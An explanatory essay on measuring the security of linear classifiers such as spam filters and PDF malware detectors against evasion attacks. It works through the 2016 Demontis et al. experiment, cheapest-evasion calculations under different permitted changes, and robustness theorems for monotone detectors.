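# Measuring classifier security: one general measure, or one for each kind of data manipulation

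## The question and the 2016 experiment that raised it

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes. Security software uses classifiers to separate malicious inputs from legitimate ones, such as spam from ordinary email or infected documents from harmless ones. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious input so that a classifier already in use labels it legitimate. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and shortly afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a filter and leave it readable. The problem persists, and the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists evasion attacks on malware classifiers, PDF scanners, Android app detectors and network intrusion detectors.

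A single number for how hard a classifier is to evade would make it easy to choose between two classifiers, but attackers differ in what they can change. A spammer can both add words to an email and remove them. Someone who hides malicious code in a PDF file can add content freely, but removing content may break the file. Can one number measure a classifier's security against both attackers, or does each set of possible changes need its own measure? The question arose from an experiment that Demontis, Russu, Biggio, Fumera and Roli presented in 2016, in which one of two classifiers was safer according to a general measure, but the other was safer against a simulated attack.

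### How a linear filter works and how a spammer gets past it

All the classifiers in that experiment were linear, the easiest kind to reason about. A linear spam filter starts from a fixed dictionary of words and turns each email into a feature vector, a list with a 1 for each dictionary word that occurs in the email and a 0 for each that does not. Training gives every word a weight, usually positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words present, plus a constant (the bias), and compares the resulting score with a threshold. With a threshold of zero, an email passes as legitimate if its score is negative. Real filters do something similar. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, that open-source filter adds up the scores of all the rules an email matches and by default marks the email as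 spam if the total is 5.0 or more.

Suppose a spam filter has a five-word dictionary with weights of 2 for "cheap", 1.5 for "pills", 0.5 for "winner", −1 for "meeting" and −0.5 for "invoice", and a bias of −1. It blocks emails that score above 0. An email with the first three words scores 2 + 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 3, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer writes "che@p" for "cheap", a human can still read the word, but it no longer matches the dictionary. The score drops to 1, and the filter still blocks the email. Disguising "pills" as well lowers the score to −0.5, and the email gets through. If the spammer could only add words, adding "meeting" and "invoice" to the original email would lower the score to 1.5. The filter would still block it, and no other word in the dictionary would lower the score further.

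The action set is all the changes that an analyst assumes the attacker can make, for example additions only. The manipulation cost is a number for how much a set of changes costs the attacker. For features that are either 0 or 1, researchers usually count the changed features. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) show in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that, when the attacker can switch any feature either way at the same cost, the best attack on a linear filter is to go through the words in descending order of absolute weight, obfuscating each one that is present with a positive weight and inserting each one that is absent with a negative weight, until the total cost reaches the attacker's limit.

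### Describing the attacker

The same authors ask the analyst to write down a full model of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability before simulating anything. A spammer's goal is to get as many spam emails as possible labelled legitimate, which security researchers class as an integrity violation. They class blocking legitimate users from a service and extracting private data as different kinds of violation. Knowledge can cover the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained weights and any feedback the classifier gives. NIST uses the terms white-box for an attacker who knows everything, black-box for one who knows little or nothing beyond the answers to queries, and gray-box for anything in between. Analysts often simulate a white-box attacker, even when that is unrealistic, because it gives the worst case.

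The action set belongs under capability, the part that matters for the choice of measure. Capability covers whether the attacker can tamper with the training data or only with inputs at the time of use, which features the attacker can change, and by how much. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, point out that most work on evasion let the attacker change every feature and limited only the number or total cost of the changes. They consider this too generous for many real settings, such as PDF malware, and add a constraint that certain feature values may rise but never fall.

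An action set is still an assumption, and attackers can use manipulations it leaves out. Biggio and Roli report that spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside attached images, which defeated filters that analyzed only words. Counting added and removed words would not have covered this attack.

### Three ways to put a number on security

A security measure is a number meant to express how well a classifier withstands attack. One such measure, which follows from the example above, is the size of the smallest change that gets a malicious input past the classifier, averaged over all malicious inputs. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2016) uses this average, called the hardness of evasion. For a spam filter, it is the mean number of words a spammer must change to get an email through.

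The security evaluation curve keeps more detail. It plots a classifier's performance against the budget of a simulated attacker, who pushes the score as low as each budget allows. Biggio, Fumera and Roli did this for eight spam filters, built with two learning methods and four dictionary sizes from 1,000 to 20,000 words. Without an attack, all eight performed about equally well, so an ordinary accuracy test gave no reason to prefer any of them. Under attack, performance fell to zero after 30 to 50 changed words, depending on the filter.

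If the threshold is fixed and the attacker's effort is measured by the number of changes, the curve determines the average. The detection rate at a budget of *k* is the share of malicious inputs that need more than *k* changes to evade detection, so the detection rates at budgets 0, 1, 2 and so on add up to the hardness of evasion. If some inputs cannot evade detection with any number of changes, like the example email when the spammer can only add words, the sum is infinite and the average is useless, but the curve still works.

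Both of these measures require simulated attacks, and a simulated attack requires an action set, so a different action set can give a different result. Weight evenness needs no simulation. The idea behind it is that a classifier which leans on a few heavily weighted features is easy to evade, since the attacker only has to deal with those few. The 2016 experiment used this formula for a classifier with *d* features:

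E = (sum of the absolute weights) / (*d* × largest absolute weight)

If all the weights have the same absolute value, E is 1. If only one weight is nonzero, E is 1/*d*, its minimum. Multiplying the bias and all the weights by the same positive constant changes neither E nor any of the classifier's decisions. For the five-word filter, the absolute weights add up to 5.5 and the largest is 2, so E = 5.5 / (5 × 2) = 0.55. E is the same whether or not the spammer can remove words, although the example email needs two changes to evade the filter if removal is allowed and can never evade it otherwise.

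An older formula, which Zhang and colleagues reproduce, also sorts the weights by size and measures how quickly their running total approaches the full sum. It ranges from 0 to 1 and gives 0.64 for the same filter. The choice of formula matters little here, because both use absolute values, which discard the sign of every weight, and both ignore the bias and the malicious inputs. Zhang and colleagues write that they know of no technique for estimating security without simulating attacks, so they presumably saw weight evenness as a rough substitute for measuring it.

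### The experiment

The Cagliari group originally set out to study the drawbacks of sparsity. A sparse classifier has many weights equal to zero, so it needs less memory and computing time, which is useful on a phone. It also bases its decisions on few features, which should help an attacker. Demontis (2018) reports the experiment and its numerical results in the doctoral thesis *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*.

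The group trained five versions of the support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for learning a linear classifier. An SVM chooses its weights by minimising its errors on the training data plus a penalty on the weights, called the regulariser, and the five versions differed only in this penalty. The standard SVM penalises the sum of the squared weights. The infinity-norm SVM penalises only the largest absolute weight, which makes the weights more equal in size and limits the effect of any single change. The 1-norm SVM penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many of them to zero. The elastic net mixes the squared and absolute penalties. The fifth version, the octagonal SVM, which the group proposed, uses a weighted mix of the 1-norm and infinity-norm penalties, and adjusting the mix trades sparsity against evenness in the weights.

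The spam data came from TREC 2007, a public collection of about 25,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam emails. The group built a dictionary from the first 5,000 emails and kept the 200 words that best separated the classes, each as a 0/1 feature. The simulated spammer could add words as easily as remove them. The PDF data had about 5,500 legitimate and 6,000 malicious files, with 114 features that counted how often certain keywords occurred. Each keyword stands for an action by an object in the file, such as opening another document stored inside it. An attacker cannot easily delete keywords without corrupting the file, so the simulated attacker could only raise the counts. According to the thesis, the most convenient attack is then to insert the same keyword as often as possible.

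The group drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples at random from each dataset and split them equally into a training set and a test set. They chose the settings of each SVM by cross-validation on the training data, maximising AUC + αE + βS. E is evenness, S is sparsity (the share of weights equal to zero), and α and β set how much each counts. Both α and β were 0.1 for the PDF data, but the group raised α to 0.2 for the spam data to favour more secure solutions. They then attacked every malicious test sample with growing budgets, repeated the whole procedure five times and averaged the results.

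The experiment measured performance by the AUC at 10% false positives. This is the average detection rate, from 0 to 1, over all thresholds at which the classifier wrongly flags at most 10% of legitimate inputs. It suits spam filtering, where losing a real email is worse than letting a spam message through.

| SVM version | PDF: weights equal to zero | PDF: E | Spam: weights equal to zero | Spam: E |
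| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0% | 47% | 0% | 37% |
| Infinity-norm | 0% | 100% | 4% | 96% |
| 1-norm | 91% | 2% | 86% | 4% |
| Elastic net | 55% | 13% | 67% | 6% |
| Octagonal | 69% | 29% | 12% | 88% |

The infinity-norm SVM was the most secure on both datasets, in that its performance fell most slowly as the attacker's budget grew. It also had the highest E on both, so weight evenness and the simulated attacks agreed on which classifier ranked first. The octagonal SVM kept what Demontis calls reasonable security with far fewer non-zero weights, at least on the PDF data. On the spam data only 12% of its weights were zero, and its mixing parameter was evidently near the infinity-norm end.

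A third test used images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as features, and compared two kinds of limit on the attacker's changes. A sparse attack limits the sum of all pixel changes, so the attacker does best by changing a few pixels a lot. A dense attack limits the Euclidean distance between the old and new image, so the attacker does best by changing many pixels slightly. The attacker tried to get an image of a 9 classified as an 8. The sparse attack succeeded against the standard, 1-norm and elastic-net SVMs and failed against the infinity-norm and octagonal ones. The dense attack succeeded against the infinity-norm, octagonal and 1-norm SVMs and failed against the standard and elastic-net ones.

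So four of the five classifiers went from safe to evaded, or the reverse, when the attack type changed, although their weights, and hence their E, stayed the same. The group offered this as a visual demonstration, using only one image and one budget per attack type, but it fits their calculation, which ties each penalty to the kind of attack it resists best. The demonstration concerns how the size of an attacker's changes is measured. The PDF data raised the separate question of whether the attacker can make a given change at all.

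### The anomaly

On the PDF data, the standard SVM had a weight evenness (E) of 47% and the octagonal SVM had 29%, so by this measure the standard SVM should have been more secure. But the octagonal SVM held up better under the simulated attack.

The group's explanation is that the PDF attack only raised feature values, while E allows for any kind of manipulation. In a linear classifier, raising a feature's value lowers the score only if the feature has a negative weight, so an attacker limited to additions cannot exploit positive weights, however large. E puts positive and negative weights into one sum and divides by the largest weight, so a single large positive weight can lower E without helping this attacker.

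E cannot exceed the share of weights that differ from zero, because zero weights add nothing to the sum but still count in *d*. For the octagonal SVM on the PDF data, that limit is 31%, and its E in the table is 29%, so its roughly 35 non-zero weights must have been nearly equal in size. The standard SVM used all 114 features, but its average weight was less than half its largest. The octagonal SVM scored lower on evenness almost entirely because it ignored most of the keywords, and adding a keyword that the classifier ignores does not help the attacker.

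None of this proves that the action set caused the disagreement. The direct test would have been to attack the same PDF classifiers with removals also allowed, which the group did not do. The spam results cannot replace that test, because the spam data differ from the PDF data in feature type (0/1 instead of counts), number of features and value of α, as well as in the action set. Because E leaves out the bias and the scores of the malicious files, it could also misrank two classifiers against an attacker with no restrictions. The group's explanation is plausible, but in this experiment it remained a conjecture about one pair of classifiers on one dataset.

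They concluded that researchers should define alternative security measures for specific kinds of data manipulation. But they also concluded that the issue "may be considered negligible", since E had still allowed them to tune the trade-off between security and sparsity properly.

The second remark is easier to accept for this experiment than in general. Tuning compares different settings of the same kind of SVM, whereas the anomaly appeared between two kinds, and a measure can be adequate for one comparison and poor for the other. E also had little influence on the tuning, so only a large error in it would have mattered much. With α at 0.1, the 18-percentage-point gap in E between the two SVMs is equivalent to 0.018 of AUC, while the octagonal SVM's extra zeros are equivalent to 0.069 in the opposite direction. The group did not repeat the tuning with a measure built for additions only,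 so they could not tell whether doing so would have produced a better classifier.

The anomaly can be read in two ways. The first is that security always depends on which changes the attacker may make, so using a measure that ignores them will sooner or later lead a designer to choose the wrong classifier. If so, when the same trained classifiers are attacked under different permitted changes, their ranking should change by margins large enough to alter a designer's choice. The second is that a classifier that is hard to evade with one kind of change is mostly hard to evade with others, and the PDF result was a small exception that doesn't rule out a general measure. Reversals should then be rare or slight, and a measure like weight evenness, which later researchers tested against simulated attacks, should track the outcome of those attacks whatever changes the attacker may make.

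## Calculation: how the cheapest evasion depends on the permitted changes

For linear classifiers, arithmetic gives the exact number of changes an attacker needs under any set of permitted changes. It also shows that which of two filters is harder to evade can depend on the changes permitted. It cannot show how often this happens with filters trained on real data.

### The cheapest evasion of a linear filter

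Take a malicious input with 0/1 features and a score *s* above zero, and let every change cost the same. Deleting a present word with a positive weight, or adding an absent word with a negative one, lowers the score by the size of that weight. Call this amount the gain of the change. In a linear classifier the gain of one change doesn't depend on the others, so the attacker again takes the largest gains first, now from a list of the permitted changes only, until the score falls below zero. The cheapest evasion takes *K* changes, where

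*K* = the smallest number for which *g*(1) + *g*(2) + … + *g*(*K*) > *s*

and *g*(1) is the largest gain. Fewer changes cannot work, because even the *K* − 1 largest gains were not enough.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, define the minimal adversarial cost as the lowest cost at which an attacker can get a negative label. They write the change in score from switching a feature as *w*(1 − 2*x*), where *w* is the weight and *x* the current value, 0 or 1. The permitted changes matter only because they determine which of these score changes the attacker can use. An attacker who can only add features is limited to the score changes from absent features, and one who can only delete features is limited to those from present features. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, use the deletion case to train a classifier. For each training example, they find the most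 damaging deletion of *K* features, which is always the deletion of the *K* features that contribute most to the correct decision.

Features that count occurrences, like the PDF keywords in the 2016 experiment, need a limit on how many copies an attacker can add. Each extra copy of a keyword with a negative weight lowers the file's score by the same amount, so without a limit, one such keyword would eventually get every malicious file past the classifier, however small its weight. In their paper on that experiment, *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) therefore capped each keyword at its highest count in the training data. That cap is part of the action set, and a different cap would alter the number of changes needed to evade the classifier.

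### Two filters that trade places

Filters A and B below use the same eight words. The same spam email contains the first four words and lacks the other four.

| Filter | Weights of present words | Weights of absent words | Bias | Score | E | Additions needed | Deletions needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −3, −1, −1, −1 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.42 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3, 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −3.5 | 2.5 | 0.42 | 3 | 1 |

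Adding the word with weight −3 takes filter A's score from 2.5 to −0.5. Each deletion from the same email lowers the score by only 1, so the spammer would need three. The reverse holds for filter B, where one deletion lowers the score by 3 and each addition lowers it by only 1.

So B is safer against a spammer who can only add words, and A is safer against one who can only delete them. No single number can rank the two filters correctly for both spammers, because any ranking, even a tie, is wrong for at least one of the spammers. This is true even of a number computed from the weights, the bias and the emails together.

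Weight evenness is wrong for both, since it scores the filters equally. The absolute weights of each filter are one 3 and seven 1s, so E is 10/24 for each. The older formula, based on sorted weights, gives 0.8 for each. Any other formula that uses only the sizes of the weights, and not which word has which weight, must also give a tie.

The gap can be much wider than three to one. Suppose a filter uses 200 words, of which an email contains 100. One word has a weight of size 100, the rest have weights of size 1, and the bias is set so that the email scores 99.5. If the heavy weight is negative and belongs to an absent word, and the present words all have positive weights, the spammer can evade the filter with either one addition or 100 deletions. Training with a penalty on the weights would be unlikely to produce such a filter. A and B are also invented, so they prove only that a reversal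 is possible.

A spammer may also replace a word with a synonym. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) points out that researchers usually measure the attacker's cost as a distance between feature vectors, which doesn't capture such substitutions. A swap changes two features, so counting changed features gives it a cost of 2, but for the spammer it may be one easy edit that leaves the sales pitch intact. Suppose each word present in the example has a synonym among the absent words. A single swap that involves the heavy weight then gains 4 against either filter, which is enough to evade it. The ranking of the two filters is therefore different for each of the three kinds of change, additions, deletions and substitutions.

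### Evenness by sign, and what it leaves out

An obvious fix is to compute evenness over only the weights that the attacker can exploit. Over the negative weights, filter A has an evenness of 6 / (4 × 3) = 0.5 and filter B has 4 / (4 × 1) = 1, which correctly ranks B first for additions. Over the positive weights, A has 1 and B has 0.5, which correctly ranks A first for deletions.

The repair works here because the email has the same score under both filters and because their smaller weights match. Suppose filter C is filter A with all four negative weights set to −3. Its evenness over the negative weights is 1, up from 0.5 for A and equal to B's, and the original E also rises, from 0.42 to 0.67. Yet one addition still evades C, and the spammer has three more ways to get through than with A.

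Evenness is a ratio of weights to weights, and the attacker's problem is how large the weights are compared with the score. An inequality makes the connection exact. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, studied Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware whose 0/1 features record things like the permissions an app requests. They show that, when an attacker makes *K* changes, the average drop in score per change is at most the mean of the *K* largest absolute weights. That mean is itself at most the largest absolute weight. The attacker must bring the score down by *s*, so

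*K* ≥ *s* / (largest absolute weight) = E × *d* × *s* / (sum of the absolute weights)

where *d* is the number of features. The second form follows from the definition of E. It explains why evenness is a sensible thing to want: if the score is a fixed share of the total weight, a higher E guarantees a higher minimum cost. It also shows what is missing from E, namely that share, which was 2.5/10 for filter B and 2.5/16 for filter C.

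For an attacker who can only add words, the size of the most negative weight replaces the largest absolute weight in the inequality. The minimum is then 2.5/3 for A and C, which rounds up to one addition, and 2.5/1 for B, which rounds up to three. All three results are correct, but the formula still gives only a lower bound. If the score is 3.5 and the absent words have one weight of −3 and many of −0.1, the formula gives two additions, but the spammer needs seven.

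For a linear classifier, sorting one list of gains per malicious input gives the exact evasion cost for any permitted set of additions and deletions. Sorting takes little computation, so there is little reason to settle for a lower bound. A formula like E is mainly useful as an objective to optimise during training.

Demontis and colleagues take the sign of the weights into account when training their Android detector. They set separate upper and lower limits on each weight because attackers can manipulate different features in different ways. An attacker can safely add a permission to an app's manifest, the file that describes the app to the phone, but cannot remove one without limiting what the app does. Only a negative weight on that feature is dangerous, so only the lower limit protects against evasion. If every lower limit is zero, the classifier is monotone, meaning that adding features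 cannot reduce its score.

### Larger action sets

Giving an attacker more options never raises the cost of the cheapest evasion, because every evasion that was possible before is still possible. If the attacker can both add and delete, the minimum cost is therefore at most the smaller of the minimum costs for adding alone and deleting alone.

A spammer who can both add and delete words can need fewer changes than one who can only do one or the other. Suppose an email contains words with weights 1.5, 1 and 0.5 and lacks words with weights −1.5, −1 and −0.5, and the bias is −0.4. The score is 2.6. Two deletions lower the score by at most 2.5, as do two additions, so a spammer limited to either kind of change needs three. A spammer who can do both needs only two, deleting the word with weight 1.5 and adding the one with weight −1.5.

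Sometimes neither adding nor deleting words is enough alone. If the only word present has weight 2, the only absent one has weight −2 and the bias is 1, the email scores 3. Deleting the first word or adding the second lowers the score to 1, and doing both lowers it to −1. Under separate security measures for additions and for deletions, this email would count as impossible to disguise, although two changes are enough. A designer who wants one figure per attacker therefore needs a third for the attacker who can do both.

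One could instead take the largest plausible action set and use the fewest changes needed for evasion under it as the general measure. An attacker limited to some of those actions would need at least that many changes. Demontis and colleagues do roughly this in the Android paper when they choose their detector's settings. They simulate an attacker who knows everything and can both add and delete features, and average the detector's performance over a range of limits on the number of changes. But the measure can be useless for ranking classifiers. Filters A and B both fall to one change when the spammer can add and delete words, so they tie, and a designer whose real opponent can only add words would miss that B is three times as hard to evade.

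The cheapest evasion depends on the cost of each change as well as on which changes are permitted. Lowd and Meek give each feature its own cost, since removing the product's name hurts a spammer more than removing another word. Forbidding a change is then equivalent to giving it infinite cost. Changing the costs can reverse the ranking of filters A and B, even when the spammer can make any change. If a deletion costs 2 and an addition 1, the cheapest evasion costs 1 against A and 2 against B. If an addition costs 2 and a deletion 1, it costs 2 against A and 1 against B.

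Working down a list of changes sorted by gain per unit of cost can also miss the cheapest evasion when the changes have different costs. Suppose a spammer must lower the score by 2.5, and can make one change that lowers it by 2 at a cost of 1 and another that lowers it by 3 at a cost of 2. The first has the better gain per unit of cost but isn't enough alone, and making both costs 3, while the second alone costs 2. Dekel and Shamir (2008) face this problem in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, where an adversary deletes features of different values up to a fixed total. Their compact training method gives an exact solution when every value is 0 or 1, and an approximate one otherwise.

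Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer must add or remove to evade a filter under three different sets of permitted changes. They trained two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features, and set both to block 10% of legitimate email. Their simulated spammer could add or remove only words from a given list, and had to find the changes by sending test messages. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and list.

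| Words the spammer could change | Naive Bayes: median cost | Naive Bayes: highest cost | Maximum entropy: median cost | Maximum entropy: highest cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 723 | 10 | 49 |
| 1,000 most common words | 34 | 761 | 12 | 72 |
| 1,000 random words | 31 | 759 | 12 | 64 |

The numbers of changed words are those the attack found, which in the median case were within 17% of the true minimum. As the calculation predicts, the attack needed the fewest changes with the longest word list. The naive Bayes filter was harder to evade on every list, requiring two to three times as many changed words as the maximum entropy model. Lowd and Meek attribute this to the maximum entropy model's larger number of heavy weights, which is the idea behind weight evenness.

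This is some support for a general measure, with two reservations. The spammer could always both add and remove words, so the three lists tested which words mattered but didn't test adding and removing separately. The figures also leave out runs in which the attack failed to get started, which made up 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy, the filter that looks weaker in the table.

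### Emails that additions can never disguise

Adding words can lower an email's score by at most the total size of the negative weights of the words it lacks. If that total does not exceed the score, no evasion by additions exists, and the cost is infinite by convention. This is sensible for a single email, but it makes the hardness of evasion infinite as well.

Suppose half of all spam gets past filter P after two additions and the other half never does, while all spam gets past filter Q after ten additions. P's hardness of evasion is infinite and Q's is 10. P's would still be infinite if only 1% of spam could never get past it and the other 99% needed one addition.

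Capping the costs, so that any cost above a limit counts as equal to the limit, fixes the arithmetic, but the choice of cap can decide the ranking. With a cap of 12, P's average is (2 + 12)/2 = 7 and Q's is 10, so Q is safer. With a cap of 30, P's average is 16 and Q's is still 10, so P is safer. The ranking reverses at a cap of 18. In Li and Vorobeychik's model, attackers weigh the success of an evasion against its cost, which suggests setting the cap at the cost where the attacker gives up.

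The alternative is to report one point of the security evaluation curve, the detection rate at a fixed budget. At a budget of five additions, P catches 50% and Q catches 100%. At a budget of ten, P still catches 50% and Q catches none. Emails that can never evade cause no problem here, because they count as caught. But the choice of budget affects the comparison, as the choice of cap did.

The two repairs are closely related, because the sum of the detection rates at budgets from 0 to *c* − 1 equals the hardness of evasion with a cap of *c*. Zhang and colleagues chose their spam filter's settings by averaging the detection rate at 1% false positives over budgets from 0 to 20 words. For an attacker who knows the filter, that average is the hardness of evasion with a cap of 21, divided by 21.

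### Matching the penalty to the attack

So far the size of an attack has been the number of changed features. For pixel values, as in the digit test, analysts can choose among several other measures. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* which training penalty corresponds to each.

The result depends on how far an attacker with a budget of 1 can lower the score. For example, a classifier might have two features with weights 3 and 4.

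| Measure of the attacker's change | Best use of a budget of 1 | Drop in score | Matching penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the absolute changes (sparse attack) | Change the second feature by 1 | 4 | Largest absolute weight (infinity-norm SVM) |
| Euclidean distance (dense attack) | Change the features by 0.6 and 0.8 | 5 | Euclidean length of the weights (standard SVM) |
| Largest single change | Change both features by 1 | 7 | Sum of the absolute weights (1-norm SVM) |

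Each way of measuring the change is a norm, a rule that assigns a size to a list of numbers. The greatest possible drop in score per unit of budget is the size of the weights under a related norm, called the dual. The sum of absolute values and the largest absolute value are duals of each other. The Euclidean norm is its own dual.

Xu and colleagues consider an adversary who disturbs the training examples, with a total budget of *c* for the whole training set. An SVM's loss on an example is zero if the example lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary, and grows in proportion as it moves the wrong way. Each unit of budget can raise the loss by at most the dual norm of the weights, so the total loss cannot rise by more than *c* times that norm, however the adversary divides the budget. If no linear classifier separates the training classes perfectly, some example is already on the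 wrong side, and the adversary can reach this maximum by using the whole budget to push that example further. In that case, training against this adversary without a penalty gives the same classifier as ordinary training with a penalty of *c* times the dual norm.

Demontis and colleagues derived the design rule of their 2016 experiment from this calculation. The rule is to use an infinity-norm SVM against sparse attacks and a standard SVM against dense ones, and their results on digit images fitted it. The calculation is also the clearest theoretical argument for attack-specific measures, because the dual norm of the weights measures security against one kind of change, and the table shows that the same weights have a different value for each kind.

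Three conditions limit how the theorem applies to evasion. The training data must not be separable. The adversary must have one budget for the entire training set, but real spammers each alter their own email and don't share a budget. With separate budgets, the dual norm still gives the largest drop in score for each email, so the same norm is still the right choice, but the exact equivalence with a simple penalty no longer holds. The most important condition here is symmetry, which requires that the adversary can raise the score as much as lower it, whatever the weights. An attacker who can only raise feature values does not satisfy this condition, so the theorem does not cover the PDF attack.

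The argument can be adapted to the case where only malicious examples change, their values can only rise, and the total rise is at most *c*. The score can then drop by at most *c* times the size of the most negative weight. The upper bound in the proof holds with the size of that weight in place of the dual norm, and it is exact whenever some malicious training example already has a positive loss. The matching penalty ignores positive weights, which is harmless against additions but lets those weights grow until a single deletion may be enough to evade the classifier.

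Penalising positive and negative weights alike can also make sense when the adversary only deletes features. Dekel and Shamir penalise the largest absolute weight, and remark that sparse weights make a classifier more vulnerable to corrupted features. Their adversary deletes features from examples of both classes. Deletion from a malicious example exploits positive weights and deletion from a legitimate one exploits negative weights, so both need a limit. A spam filter's opponent alters only spam, so its deletions exploit only positive weights.

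For 0/1 features, the difference between sparse and dense attacks disappears. Switching *K* features changes the input by *K* in the sum of absolute changes and by √*K* in Euclidean distance. Both increase with *K*, so the smallest change that evades the classifier is the same set of switches under either norm. In a word-based spam filter, whether the attacker may add words, remove them or do both can therefore matter a great deal, while the choice between these norms does not affect which evasion is smallest.

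Even where the theorem applies, the matching penalty is not always the best one, because the equivalence concerns loss on the training data, while a designer cares about new inputs. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculated the error on new inputs for linear classifiers trained against simulated attacks with various penalties. They assumed Gaussian data, let the numbers of features and training examples grow together, and checked the formulas against simulations with 1,000 features. For attacks that change every feature by up to a fixed amount, the dual penalty (the sum of the absolute weights) beat the standard squared penalty when attacks were strong and training data scarce. As attacks weakened, the best penalty shifted smoothly from the sum of absolute weights towards the sum of squares, and at moderate strengths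 a penalty between the two beat both. The best choice therefore depends on the attacker's budget as well as on the kind of change.

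## Theorems: when robustness to one kind of change carries over to another

The calculations for linear filters cover one filter at a time, whereas a theorem can cover every possible classifier. According to the theorems on evasion, if there is no limit on how much the attacker may change, a classifier that is robust to two kinds of change is always robust to their combination, but few useful classifiers are robust to both. If the amount is limited, robustness to each kind need not carry over to the combination, and on some data no classifier can resist both.

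### Robustness as an ordering of programs

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, start from programs instead of feature vectors. They take a set M of transformations that an attacker can apply to a program (an action set), and write P ≤ P′ if some sequence of these transformations turns program P into program P′. For example, if the attacker can only append sections to a Windows program, then P ≤ P′ when P′ is P with extra sections appended. Most pairs of programs have no order, because the attacker can't turn either one into the other. If the attacker can undo a change, both P ≤ P′ and P′ ≤ P can hold for two different programs.

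A detector is robust to M if no sequence of transformations in M changes its verdict from malicious to benign. Formally, if P ≤ P′ and the score of P reaches the detection threshold, the score of P′ must reach it too.

Their Proposition 1 gives a way to build such detectors, which is to train a monotone classifier on features that no transformation in M can lower. The one-line proof is that the attacker can only raise feature values, which never lowers a monotone classifier's score, so a score above the threshold stays above it. No transformation in M can lower the keyword counts in the 2016 PDF experiment, and a linear classifier without negative weights is monotone.

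Many common features do not meet this condition. An attacker who can only add text to a program cannot lower the number of times a given byte occurs, but can easily lower that byte's share of the total. Substitutions cause a similar problem. In an example from Gimenez and colleagues, an attacker replaces calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to CreateFileEx, which lowers one count and raises the other. The sum of the two counts stays the same, so a detector that uses the sum instead meets the condition.

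Proposition 2 states the converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. The proof orders feature vectors by the detector's score and replaces each one with a new vector that rises with the score. The new classifier takes a new vector, finds an original vector that corresponds to it, and returns the original's score. Its output matches the detector's, and it is monotone by construction.

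One step of the proof wrongly assumes that a transformation can never lower a robust detector's score. The definition only forbids the score from falling below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector can be robust even though some transformation lowers a program's score from 0.9 to 0.8, and the new features would then decrease too. Using the detector's verdict as the only new feature, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, fixes this. Robustness means that no transformation lowers this feature, and a classifier that returns it is monotone.

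The converse helps little in practice. In the repaired proof, the transformed feature is the classification itself, so a designer must already have a robust detector to compute it. Because the proposition says that a suitable transformation exists whenever a robust detector does, Gimenez and colleagues search for such a transformation by training it together with a monotone classifier.

Their Proposition 3 shows how this search depends on the action set. It assumes that each transformation adds a fixed change vector to the feature vector, whatever the program, and that there are finitely many change vectors. A linear layer in front of the monotone classifier must map each change vector to an output with no negative components. Because the layer is linear, its output for a sequence of transformations changes by the sum of these outputs, so no sequence can lower any input to the monotone classifier.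 For the CreateFile substitution, this means that no component may give CreateFileEx a smaller weight than CreateFile. Each new transformation the attacker learns adds a condition that the layer must meet.

So the characterisation has a general form, but each action set needs a new transformation of the features. It gives only a yes or a no, so it isn't a security measure. A detector that misses one altered file in a million fails the definition, and so does one that misses them all.

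The framework also has no manipulation costs. A transformation is either in M or not, and the attacker may use those in M as often as they like. Gimenez and colleagues defend this for malware by arguing that nobody looks at a program's bytes, so a heavily altered program is worth as much to the attacker as a lightly altered one. They acknowledge that some changes are harder than others. Ready-made tools can add sections, but removing a static import (a function the program is set to load) requires the source code, which a criminal who rents malware may not have. The framework can account for this only by leaving the harder changes out of M. It fits spam less well, since every disguised word makes the message a little harder to read.

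### Unlimited changes of two kinds

Under this definition, a detector that is robust to both additions and deletions for all programs is also robust to any mixture of the two. If an attacker makes one change of either kind to a flagged program, the detector still flags the result, so the next change also starts from a flagged program, and so on to the end of the sequence. A designer who has proved both properties doesn't need a third proof for attackers who combine them.

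The earlier email that neither additions nor deletions could disguise, but one of each could, is consistent with this. The two-word filter was robust to additions for that email, not for all emails. After the spammer deletes the email's only word, the filter still flags it, but one addition is then enough to get it through. The argument also needs robustness on half-altered inputs like this one, and a test set of real malware or spam may not contain any.

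Robustness to both additions and deletions is very restrictive. An attacker who can add and delete every 0/1 feature can turn any feature vector into any other, so a robust classifier that flags one input must flag them all. The only robust classifiers are therefore the two constant ones, which flag everything or nothing. With two features, for example, there are four possible inputs and 16 possible classifiers. Six of these are robust to additions, six to deletions, and only the two constant ones to both. If there are some features the attacker can't change, a robust classifier can use those in any way but must ignore the rest.

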